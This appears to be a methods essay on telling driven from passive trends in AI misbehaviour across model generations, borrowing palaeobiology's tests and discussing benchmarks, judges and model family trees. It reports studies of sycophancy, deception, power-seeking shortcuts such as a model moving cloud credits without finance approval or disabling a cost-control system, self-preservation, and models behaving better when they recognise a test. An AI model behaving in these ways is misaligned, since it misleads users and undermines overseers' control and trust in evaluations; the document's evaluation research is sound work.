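# Telling driven from passive trends in AI behaviour across model generations

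## How a trend can arise with or without a push

Driven and passive trends are two ways the average of a group can rise over a long period. In a driven trend, most members of the group tend to change in the same direction. In a passive trend, members move up about as often as down, but they can't fall below a lower limit, so the group can spread only upwards and its average rises. Palaeobiologists, who study the history of life through fossils, worked out the distinction while arguing over why animals have become larger and more complex since life began.

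The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because researchers score successive AI models for unwanted behaviour. The behaviours considered here are sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts support), deception, and power-seeking (acting to gain or keep resources, influence or continued operation beyond what the task calls for). A chart of newer models scoring higher than older ones on one of these does not by itself show that anything in how developers build models pushes the behaviour up. Scores that wander without any push can rise in the same way if they started near their lowest possible value.

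### What a rising line leaves out

A chart of this kind summarises many models with one number per period, usually the mean score and sometimes the maximum, which is the score of the worst model. Such charts seldom show the minimum, which is the score of the least affected model, or the spread of the scores.

Five imaginary models deceive users in 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 per cent of test cases, and five later ones do so in 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 per cent. The mean has risen from 1 to 3 per cent and the maximum from 2 to 10. The three lowest scores have not changed, so the minimum and the median are the same as before, but someone who saw only the mean would say that models had become more deceptive.

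The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that his own field had made this mistake for a century. In *Trends as changes in variance*, an address published in 1988, he argued that biologists had focused on extreme values and averages, and had mistaken changes in the variety within a group for the steady progress of a single thing. One of his two main examples was that no baseball hitter now finishes a season with a batting average of .400 (a hit in 40 per cent of official attempts), which fans see as a decline. Gould's explanation was that the spread of averages shrank as play improved, with the best and worst both moving towards the middle. The highest value in a group can therefore fall while the group improves, or rise while most of its members stay the same.

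### A fair walk beside a wall

*Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* recounts Gould's best-known illustration of a passive trend, from his 1996 book *Full House*. A drunkard staggers at random along a pavement with the wall of a bar on one side. The wall blocks him on that side, so over time he strays away from it, though nothing draws him towards the street. Gould held that life moved away from minimal complexity in the same way, without natural selection favouring complex forms.

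The picture is easy to put into numbers. Place a walker on zero and toss a fair coin at each turn: heads moves the walker up one unit, tails down one. Zero is the floor, so from there the only possible move is up. Over many such walkers, the mean height after *n* steps is close to

√(2*n*/π),

which gives 4 after 25 steps and 8 after 100.

The formula can be derived from a walk without a floor. Flipping every stretch of the path below zero so that it lies above produces a walk that behaves exactly like one with a floor. The height in the walk with a floor therefore equals the distance from the starting point in the walk without one. Without a floor, positions after *n* steps form roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √*n*. The mean distance from the centre of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The standard deviation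 is 5 after 25 steps and 10 after 100, so the mean heights are about 4 and 8.

The floor at zero causes all of that rise. Walkers above zero are equally likely to move up or down, so on average they gain nothing from the next step. Only those at zero are sure to move up, so each step raises the mean by exactly the share of walkers at zero at the time. That share is about 8 per cent after 100 steps and keeps falling as the group spreads out, so the mean needs four times as many steps to double. The maximum grows faster in absolute terms. Among a thousand walkers, the highest is typically at about 17 after 25 steps and about 34 after 100.

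If the coin is loaded to come up heads six times in ten, a walker above the floor moves up by 0.2 per step on average, instead of zero. This average is the bias per step. The group's mean reaches about 7 after 25 steps and about 22 after 100, and from then on it grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. The curves for the loaded and fair coins are easy to tell apart in long, clean records, but they could be confused if there are only four or five noisy points and the expected step size is unknown. The bottom of the group shows the difference more clearly. After 100 steps, only about 2 in 1,000 walkers with the loaded coin are on the floor, compared with 80 in 1,000 with the fair coin.

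Without the floor, and with a fair coin, the mean stays at zero, but the highest of a thousand walkers will usually have passed 30 by the hundredth step. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of evolution above the species level, counts this case as a passive trend and credits Gould with showing how the habit of watching the leading edge misled people. The same applies to any chart of the most deceptive model released each year. The record can climb with neither a push nor a floor, and it will climb faster if developers release more models, since each release is another draw.

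### Why a group might start at the bottom

A floor produces a trend only if the group begins near it. Stanley (1973), in *An Explanation for Cope's Rule*, gave a reason why animal groups should begin there. Cope's rule, named after the nineteenth-century American palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope, is the generalisation that most animal groups have evolved towards larger bodies. Stanley argued that large species need specialised bodies simply to function at their size, and that a specialised animal is an unlikely ancestor for a group with a very different way of life. New groups therefore tend to descend from small species. Once a group has begun small, most of the room for variety is at larger sizes, so its mean size rises as it diversifies. Stanley rejected the more obvious explanation, that bigger animals have an advantage because they can catch more prey and fend off more predators.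 He concluded that the rule is better understood as evolution from small size than as evolution towards large size, and added that Cope had seen it that way too.

The lower limit in this argument is physical. In birds and mammals, the rate at which the body burns energy relative to its size starts to rise sharply once weight falls to around 4 to 5 grams. Many species are slightly heavier than that and hardly any are lighter. Raia and colleagues (2012), describing the passive reading of Cope's rule, put the limit for mammals at about 2 grams.

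Stanley noticed that changes in size tend to be proportional to size, so large species take larger steps, which a walk with unit steps does not capture. If an animal of 10 kilograms is equally likely to double or halve in size, its expected size is 12.5 kilograms, so the mean rises. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are steps of equal length, the mean does not rise. Whether a process counts as unbiased therefore depends partly on the scale.

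### McShea's definition

The terms "driven" and "passive" in their present sense go back to a 1994 paper by the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea. Gregory (2008), in *Evolutionary Trends*, a review for non-specialists, defines them by the forces acting on lineages. A lineage is a line of descent, which for AI means a line of models in which each one grows out of, or directly succeeds, the one before. A trend is driven if the forces are homogeneous, meaning that they point mostly the same way across most of the group, and passive if they differ from one part of the range to another. The walk with a floor is passive, since the only upward force acts on walkers at zero. Gregory compares a driven trend to iron filings moving towards a magnet and a passive one to particles diffusing out of a crowded region.

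A passive trend can still be of interest, and each change in it can have a cause, but the causes do not add up to a direction. A driven trend can arise without natural selection, for example when a quirk of development makes some changes easier than others. Selection can also produce a passive trend, by weeding out everything below a certain limit. Gregory also stresses that a trend may be passive at one scale and driven at another. For instance, each family within a group may spread passively from its own lower limit while the limits themselves rise from family to family.

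The classification does settle how far one may extrapolate. McShea's illustration, which Gregory quotes, is intelligence in primates. If intelligence has risen because something favours it in most primate lineages, then it is reasonable to forecast a further increase in the human line. If the rise is passive, the upward force acts only on lineages near the bottom, and a species far out in the upper tail is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. Likewise, a fair walker who has reached 20 after 100 steps has an expected next step of zero, no matter how steeply the group's mean has risen.

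### What happened when biologists checked

Horses were long the textbook case of Cope's rule, with museum displays showing a small forest animal growing by stages into the modern horse. Gregory reports that, according to closer work on the fossils, horses stayed between roughly 10 and 50 kilograms for the first 35 million years of their 55-million-year history. The group then diversified. Some lines grew, others hardly changed, and several shrank, including the dwarf horses of the genus *Nannippus*. The steady growth in the displays appears only if one draws a line from the earliest horse to the one surviving genus. If *Nannippus* had been the survivor, that line would show little growth. Gould found a comparable pattern in planktonic foraminifers, single-celled sea organisms with shells, in which Cope's rule appeared three separate times as the number of species grew from small founders.

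A passive process does not always explain a trend. Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals*, compiled body sizes for 17,208 genera (groups of closely related species) over 542 million years. The mean volume of a marine animal rose by a factor of 150 and the maximum by a factor of more than 100,000, while the minimum fell by a factor of less than 10. These figures are consistent with a passive trend, since the maximum rose greatly and the minimum did not rise. The researchers then simulated the process with a model described in Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds*. The model began with the smaller species in each major animal group and let every species branch, persist or die out, with each new species larger or smaller than its ancestor. When size changed at random and had no effect on survival,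 the simulation could not reproduce the growth in the mean and the maximum.

Unbiased change from a small start was therefore not enough to explain the increase, but this does not mean that most lineages were under pressure to grow. The headline in Stanford News is less precise on this point than the study. Heim and colleagues attribute most of the increase to differences in how fast whole classes of animals diversified. Classes whose animals were already large early on gave rise to more genera than classes of small animals, so they came to make up more of the total and the average rose. This is called sorting, which means that a group's average changes because some families multiply or vanish faster than others. Biologists disagree about how to classify it. According to *Approaches to Macroevolution*, the wider category of "active" trends includes sorting, while McShea's "driven" trend excludes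 it. On McShea's definition, then, the best-documented size increase in the sea is mostly neither passive diffusion nor a driven trend.

### From animals to AI models

Early language models are a plausible counterpart to Stanley's small founders. A rate of deception cannot fall below zero, and these models may have scored close to zero because they lacked the ability to deceive. A system that cannot keep track of what its reader believes can hardly mislead anyone on purpose, and one that cannot stay on a task for more than a few steps cannot gather resources or resist being switched off. If later models gained the ability to deceive and then varied in how they used it, the mean rate would rise without any general tendency towards deception.

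The trend could also be driven, with growing ability or something in training raising the behaviour in nearly every line of models. In that case, the next generation should score higher still. A passive trend requires a low start, but a driven trend can start low too, so a low start is not evidence against a driven trend. The average can also rise through sorting, without any line changing, if developers with more sycophantic models release more of them.

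Palaeobiologists have devised tests to tell driven from passive trends, but no published study appears to have applied them to AI behaviour. The tests have already been used beyond fossils. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*, for example, applies them to bacterial genomes. Three of the tests matter most here. The minimum test checks whether the lowest scores in the group rise along with the mean. The ancestor–descendant test counts how often successors score higher or lower than their predecessors, away from the floor. The subclade test checks whether scores within families far from the floor are skewed in the same direction as those of the whole group. Gregory rates the ancestor–descendant test as the most powerful, and notes that biologists often use several tests together because no single one is conclusive.

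## Measuring sycophancy, deception and power-seeking on a scale with a floor

The tests for driven and passive trends need a score for every model and a known lower limit. Body size meets both needs because a kilogram is the same in every species and nothing weighs less than zero. Behaviour has no natural unit, so researchers score it by choosing situations, grading what a model does in them and averaging the grades. Those choices determine where the lower limit lies and how close to it a model can come.

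### Sycophancy

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" for very different things. Forty-four papers covered models that openly give up a correct answer to please the user, and only one covered models that quietly lower their standards for a user they take to be less able. The behaviour tested affects which models look worst. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models give way to a user who disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic in *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tested how far models flatter and validate people who ask for personal advice.

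The most common measure is a switching rate. The tester asks a question, objects to the answer or suggests a wrong one, and counts how often the model changes its answer. In SycEval, models switched in 58.2 per cent of cases, but in 43.5 per cent of all cases they moved from a wrong answer to a right one, which is an improvement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, keeping only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options swap places. The rate is the share of these questions on which at least one stated wrong opinion changes the answer. Without such a screen, a weak model that is guessing can look very sycophantic, because its guesses change easily.

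A switching rate cannot fall below zero, but a model at zero is not necessarily good, since it may simply ignore the user. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, a 2025 paper, looked at 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. After simple training on examples of resisting the user, the models accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of valid corrections. Sinha, in *SycoBench-600*, therefore measures both whether models resist wrong suggestions and whether they accept correct ones.

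Other measures have a neutral point well inside their range. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on a decision, such as how much money to give to a stranger, before some of them discussed it with a chatbot. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then compared each conversation with a list of 201 possible arguments and marked the ones the chatbot had raised. On average, 62 per cent of the arguments raised supported the user's leaning. An impartial adviser would be at about 50 per cent and a contrarian one below that. A high share could also mean that most users leaned towards the better option, but the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the user leaned towards the side that argument supported. The researchers also applied the measure to the opening replies of 102 other models.

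People do not score zero on these scales either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, used as the judge, classed 19.3 per cent of human answers to ELEPHANT's advice questions as validating the person asking and 63.3 per cent as accepting the person's framing of the problem. A model that scored zero on accepting the framing would be far more argumentative than the people who wrote those answers.

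*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) avoids the problem by using a measure that can be negative. For each of 349 claims, language models write 32 prompts whose imaginary users range from sceptical to convinced. Judge models estimate the probability that each prompt implies for the claim, then the probability implied by the tested model's reply. The score is 100 times the slope of the second estimate on the first. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's, zero means it does not move with the user's, and a negative score means it moves the other way. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored about zero and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 28.

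A model can be contrarian as well as sycophantic, so neutrality is not a floor for sycophancy. If models start out neutral and change without being pushed in either direction, some should become sycophantic and others contrarian, and the average should stay neutral. A measure that counts only wrong answers adopted from the user scores both neutral and contrarian models at zero, so it creates a floor that the behaviour doesn't have.

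### Deception

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines deception in its audits as giving false information to achieve an objective or avoid detection. A false statement made by mistake therefore doesn't count. Judging whether a model was deceptive requires reading the whole conversation, and researchers now mostly use another model to do this.

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the procedure. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to test. Some seeds concern power-seeking or self-preservation. An auditor model plays the user, invents the replies of any software tools, and talks to the target model over many turns. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 for deception, sycophancy and other behaviours. In the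 first results, from 111 seeds, the average scores for deceiving the user were all below about 0.08.

Those scores look close to the floor, but how close depends partly on the choice of seeds. If half the seeds give a model no occasion to deceive, they pull its average towards zero. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore warns that the scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) puts models under more deliberate pressure. Its benchmark has 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. In one, a user asks for help pitching a business that loses 90 dollars on every customer, and cites experience at a famous start-up programme when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scores each response from 1 to 5, where 5 is ideal conduct, so the floor for misbehaviour is at the top of the scale. On strategic deception, the 24 models ranged from 1.28 to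 4.96, almost the full scale. Deception scores can therefore cluster near the floor in one test and spread widely in another.

### Power-seeking

For power-seeking, researchers can often check what a model did without relying on a judge. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave models seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits, and the model can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, a cost-control system is about to end a training run, and the model can disable it. Such acts are "instrumental" because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, though some of the benchmark's shortcuts are just ordinary rule-breaking.

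Each task came in eight versions. The baseline forbids the shortcut and leaves the approved route open. The others add monitoring, make the rules vague, describe the task as critical, add an existential threat, permit the shortcut, permit it but make it useless, or block the approved route. Ten models attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the state of the computer afterwards, and the researchers adjusted two results by hand.

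The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Blocking the approved route had the largest effect, raising the count from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Declaring the task critical made no difference. Models took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless than when it was useful, which suggests that they took it because it worked. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the approved route was blocked in the credits task, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

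Zero is a real lower limit for power-seeking, and a well-behaved model should score zero when the shortcut is forbidden. Power-seeking therefore fits the picture of a walker beside a wall better than sycophancy does. The headline rate of 5.1 per cent still depends on the mix of versions. It would be 1.9 per cent with the baseline alone and 17.6 per cent with the blocked route alone. The published differences also imply that about 18 of the 86 cases come from versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut, so the headline rate does not measure disobedience alone.

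### Three kinds of floor

A score of zero can mean different things. The logical floor is zero, the lowest value a rate can take. The ability floor is the level at which a model stays because it lacks the skill to misbehave. The detection floor is the lowest rate a test of a given size can distinguish from zero.

The ability floor can shift between generations, because a model's successors may gain a skill it lacked. In *Instrumental Choices*, models completed 98.9 per cent of the valid runs in which the approved route was open, so few lacked the skill for the ordinary work. But getting round a blocked route takes additional skill, so a model that never does it may be unable rather than unwilling.

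The detection floor follows from the arithmetic of chance. If a model deceives at a true rate *p*, the probability of seeing no deception in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a behaviour never appears in 200 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate is about 1.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each showed no instances of the behaviour in 168 runs, which gives a limit of 1.8 per cent. Each model faced the blocked route in only 21 runs, which gives a limit of 13 per cent for that condition. These limits are calculated from the published counts and do not appear in the paper. They are somewhat too low because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

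False alarms can also hold a score above zero. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had models review the 86 positive runs, and in three of them the logs did not support a shortcut. In two of those three, the software had apparently mistaken commands that read a file for attempts to change it. If a test raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of runs, its lowest scores will stay near 1 per cent however well the best models behave.

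### The choice of scale

Rises from 1 to 2 per cent and from 20 to 40 per cent are the same size on a logarithmic scale, because both are doublings, but on a linear scale they are 1 and 20 percentage points. Stanley noticed a similar difference with animals that double or halve in size. For AI models, the choice of scale can reverse the direction of a trend.

A logarithmic scale has no natural place for a ceiling, however, and a rate of 60 per cent cannot double. The usual remedy is the logit, or log-odds:

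logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. It is zero at 50 per cent and stretches both ends of the scale equally, so a rise from 1 to 2 per cent is as large as one from 98 to 99. For probabilities near zero, it is almost the same as the logarithm of the probability. Botas and colleagues use the logit because a small change in probability near certainty can reflect a great deal of evidence. On this scale, a rise from 95 to 99 per cent is about eight times as large as one from 50 to 55.

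Three imaginary models and their successors show how much the choice can matter:

| Change in deception rate | Percentage points | Doublings | Logit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% to 4% | +2 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| 3% to 6% | +3 | +1.00 | +0.72 |
| 40% to 30% | −10 | −0.42 | −0.44 |
| Average step | −1.7 | +0.53 | +0.33 |

The bias per step is negative in percentage points and positive on the other two scales, and both results are correct. Percentage points are the better guide to how many users a group of models will deceive. A scale on which steps are about equally large at every level is better for detecting a push, because otherwise a few high-scoring models dominate the average.

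The logit also removes the logical floor, because it maps a rate of zero to minus infinity. The mean rate can still rise without any bias towards increases, just as mean body size rises when animals are equally likely to double or halve in size.

A model with no recorded cases has no finite logit, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to both the number of cases and the number of non-cases. A model with no cases then scores −5.8 after 168 trials and −7.6 after 1,000, so a developer who merely runs a longer test will appear to have improved the model.

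### Why one misalignment score is not enough

Petrova and Burden also asked whether their 37 behaviours rise and fall together. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. That combination captured 60.2 per cent of the variation, and they call it a general alignment factor. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with that factor. Deception has a loading of 0.955, sycophancy 0.885 and power-seeking 0.737. Self-preservation is the only one of the 37 with a negative loading (−0.113).

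With 24 models, a correlation of −0.113 is too small to distinguish from zero, so it is safest to treat self-preservation as unrelated to the rest. The direction of the correlation is also unclear. A model that supports keeping its own off-switch scores 5, so a negative loading should mean that generally better-behaved models accept shutdown slightly less. But Petrova and Burden write at one point that these models show less self-preservation, which is the opposite.

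The result still shows why each behaviour needs its own test for a trend. Power-seeking in the broad sense includes both gaining resources and resisting shutdown, but here the two are barely correlated. An overall score can also hide a large change in one behaviour. If 36 behaviours each improved by 0.1 points and self-preservation worsened by 2 points, the average of all 37 would still improve by 0.04.

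### How a change in the test can look like a trend

Judges differ in how strict they are. Petrova and Burden's three judges gave the same 450 or so transcripts average scores of 4.15 (Gemini 3 Pro), 4.06 (Claude Opus 4.5) and 3.43 (GPT-5.2). They largely agreed on which responses were better, so rankings within one test are fairly reliable. But replacing the strictest judge with the most lenient one between two generations would produce an apparent improvement of 0.72 points, about 40% of the 1.74-point gap between the best and worst of the 24 models.

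How the questions are asked can matter even more. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) classified Llama 4 Maverick as sycophantic on 34.2 per cent of topics when the user asked direct questions, and on 94.7 per cent when the user argued. In the Pander Score, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user raised its agreement with users by 45 per cent. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that even the permitted length of a reply affects whether a model gives in to an objection or corrects itself. Results from a consumer app may also not match those from the API, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes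 of large language models* (2026).

A benchmark built from one generation's failures tends to overstate how much the next has improved. Suppose that an old and a new model each misbehave at random in 10 per cent of 1,000 scenarios, and a researcher keeps only the 100 in which the old model failed. The old model fails all of those 100 and the new one about 10, although they are equally bad. Real benchmarks are not this crude, but there is pressure to select scenarios in a similar way. *Petri 2.0* recommends that researchers sometimes try out draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because these misbehave more readily and so show whether a seed can elicit anything. New models may also have seen a published test in their training data, a risk that Anthropic gives as one reason evaluations go out of date.

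### Evaluation awareness

Running old and new models through the same test, with the same judge, removes many of these differences, but not evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model would deceive in 10 per cent of real cases but never deceives when it recognises a test. If it recognises one test in ten, its measured rate is 9 per cent. If its successor has the same tendency but recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 5 per cent, and deception appears to have fallen by almost half.

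Test recognition varies between generations. In *Petri 2.0*, statements about being in a test were more common from Gemini 3 Pro than from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more common still from recent Claude models. In the same audit, newer models generally behaved better than their predecessors, and some of that improvement could come from awareness of being tested.

Anthropic tried two remedies in that release. It added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and requires a rewrite if the move is implausible. It also revised the seeds by hand, adding concrete background and making opportunities for misconduct less obvious. Together these changes cut stated awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the classifier alone and 21.7 per cent for the new seeds alone. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most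 models, which is some evidence that awareness had not been suppressing much misbehaviour. However, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and the transcripts suggested that some had overlooked the subtler opportunities. A more realistic test can therefore lower a score without any change in the model's willingness to misbehave.

Later work made test conditions more realistic. In May 2026, Anthropic announced an add-on for Petri's third version that can run tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software. In a separate experiment from Anthropic's fellows programme, access to real instructions, tools and code raised the auditor's success rate in realism comparisons from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

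All of this work depends largely on what models write. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 transcripts out of 1,680 in which the model clearly stated that it was aware of the test, and in ten of those it did not take the shortcut. They could not count the runs in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

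## Which AI models count as ancestors and descendants

If one model deceives users in 3 per cent of tests and another in 5 per cent, the difference counts as a step only if the higher-scoring model was developed from the other or directly replaced it. The ancestor–descendant and subclade tests need a family tree, but the minimum test uses only scores and release dates. Biologists can assume that offspring inherit genes, but what a new AI model inherits from an old one depends on which of several methods developers used to make it.

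### Kinds of descent

Fine-tuning is the closest counterpart to biological descent. A developer takes an existing model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it learned in training, and trains them further on a smaller set of examples. The new model starts as an exact copy of its parent, including its unwanted behaviours, and the further training changes only part of it.

Developers also continue training from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, using far more data than they would for fine-tuning. The new version starts as a copy too, but long training can change nearly all of it.

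A model trained from scratch starts from random weights rather than its predecessor's, even if it shares the predecessor's name and has a higher version number. It resembles its predecessor only as far as the developer reuses the same data, training methods and rules for good behaviour. Developers of closed models, whose weights are secret, seldom disclose whether they trained a new version from scratch or from a checkpoint. The two versions form a lineage either way, because one directly succeeds the other. But if the new version was trained from scratch, the differences between them reflect all the changes in the developer's methods combined.

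Merging combines the weights of several models, so the child has two or more parents. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", but its weights come from its own base model.

In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) measured how far apart related models' weights are as an angle, from 0 for identical models to about 1.57 radians (a right angle) for unrelated ones. Ritch compared this angle with a distance between the models' outputs, calculated using the method from *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024). The output distance starts at 0 and has no upper limit. The figures below are medians.

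| Relationship | Pairs | Distance in weights | Distance in outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning | 59 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Merged model and a parent | 32 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Continued training | 9 | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Distilled student and its own base | 11 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 4 (weights), 7 (outputs) | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Separate training, same developer | 3,807 | 1.57 | 0.78 |
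| Separate training, different developers | 2,625 | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Separately trained models from one developer have unrelated weights, but their outputs are more alike than those of models from different developers. A new version can therefore resemble the old one without descending from it in the strict sense. A model that continues training from its predecessor's weights does descend from it, but the two sets of weights end up looking almost unrelated. Ritch found the same loss of resemblance in Pythia, a set of research models with published checkpoints. Two training runs that began with identical weights were 0.38 apart after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, even though they used nearly the same data.

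The distillation figures come from very few pairs. The median student's outputs were no closer to its teacher's than its base model's had been (0.99 against 0.80), but the 95 per cent interval for students runs from 0.45 to 1.73, so the comparison is too imprecise to show how much behaviour passes through distillation.

### Biased change on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest study of model family trees, collected the records of all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anyone who uploads a model can tag it with the model it came from, and the study linked these tags into trees. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. To compare relatives, the study kept only fine-tuning links, which gave 191,072 parent–child pairs. It left out merges,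 because a merged model has several parents, and compressed copies and small add-ons, because developers rarely build further models from them.

The traits came from each model's record, which lists details such as its licence, languages and task. The researchers counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight, and measured how much each pair of records overlapped. Relatives were more alike than random pairs. But siblings (two fine-tunes of the same parent) were more alike than parent and child, which random change would not produce.

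A little algebra shows why. Suppose that each child differs from its parent in some trait by a shift *b* common to all children, plus a random change of its own with variance σ². The expected squared differences are

parent and child: *b*² + σ²

two siblings: 2σ².

If *b* is zero, siblings differ more from each other than either does from the parent. They are closer to each other than to the parent only if *b*² is larger than σ², meaning the common shift outweighs the random changes. The same reasoning applies to the overlap between two records, even though that overlap is not a single number on a line.

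A shift shared by siblings may not reflect a choice by developers. Some upload tools fill in documentation automatically, which makes siblings alike. Large families also dominate the comparison, because a parent with 500 fine-tunes supplies 124,750 pairs of siblings.

Laufer and colleagues then followed single traits. The licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child links. For each pair of the 20 most common licences, they checked which direction of change was more frequent. They found an ordering of the licences that agreed with 132 of 140 of these directions and with 84 per cent of the individual changes. They estimated that random change would give about half agreement. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because they chose the ordering that fitted best, but still far below 132 of 140. The changes were mostly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones, sometimes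 against the terms of the parent's licence. Models also went from supporting many languages to few, usually English. Model cards, the documents that describe each model, were about twice as long for parents as for children, and about 30 per cent of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

The shortening of model cards cannot be a passive trend, because the cards moved towards the minimum length of zero, not away from it. But it could result from which models developers choose as parents. If developers prefer to build on well-documented models, parents will have unusually long cards, and their children's cards will be shorter even if the average card length never changes. Similarly, if people mostly fine-tune the best-behaved models, the children will tend to behave worse than their parents even without a general push towards worse behaviour.

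Researchers can therefore measure biased change on real model trees, though so far they have done so only for traits that people record about models, not for behaviour. The trees also depend on self-reported parent labels, which are optional and unverified, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). Ritch checked 101 labels and found two models whose weights looked unrelated to the declared parent's, and 11 that were closer to a different model than to the one listed. Eight of those 11 named the chat-tuned version of a Qwen model as their parent, but their weights almost exactly matched the version without chat tuning. If the two versions differ in sycophancy, a parent-to-child change calculated from the label would be measured from the wrong model.

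### Inferring a tree from outputs

Closed models have no public weights and often no stated parent. PhyloLM infers relationships from what models write, by analogy with population genetics. A context, such as the opening of a solution to a maths problem, plays the part of a gene, and the token (a word or piece of a word) that a model adds plays the part of an allele, a variant of that gene. The researchers give each model the same contexts many times and record how often each continuation appears. The similarity of two models is

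*S* = Σ *P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ *P*₁² × Σ *P*₂²),

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two models' probabilities for the same continuation and the sums run over all continuations of all contexts. The distance is −ln *S*. If one model always continues "I" with "like", and another writes "like" and "prefer" equally often, *S* is 0.5/√0.5, or about 0.71, and the distance is 0.35. A standard algorithm from genetics, neighbour joining, then builds a tree whose branch lengths match the distances as closely as possible.

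Yax and colleagues chose 128 contexts with 32 samples each and applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. It exactly recovered the branching of five fine-tuned descendants of Mistral 7B whose history was public. With programming contexts instead of mathematical ones, the branching was still right but the root was in the wrong place. Across all the models, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia and some Falcon and GPT-3 models were mixed together, probably because their developers had trained them on versions of the same web archive, Common Crawl.

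Neighbour joining puts every model at the tip of a branch, as if all ancestors were extinct. Mistral 7B is still in use, so it appears beside its own descendants. In a harder test, Ritch asked whether the methods could separate each of 49 known families from everything else with a single branch. PhyloLM separated 20 families, and Spanner, which requires access to the model weights, separated 35. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports similar results using a different output fingerprint. The nearest neighbour belonged to the right family for 59.5 per cent of 163 models, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance, but whole families did not form compact clusters.

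Another problem is that chat services add hidden text around the user's prompt, so two models may not be completing the same context. Only 14 of the 45 closed models in PhyloLM were free of this, so the models whose ancestry is most secret are also the hardest to place. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also objects to using PhyloLM on chat models because of this hidden text.

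Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared models by the meaning of their whole answers. They put 600 questions to each of 305 open models from 153 organisations, and a separate model turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They joined each model's lists into one and used a random projection to compress it to 128 numbers, the model's "DNA". They then built a tree from the distances between the models' DNA, again by neighbour joining.

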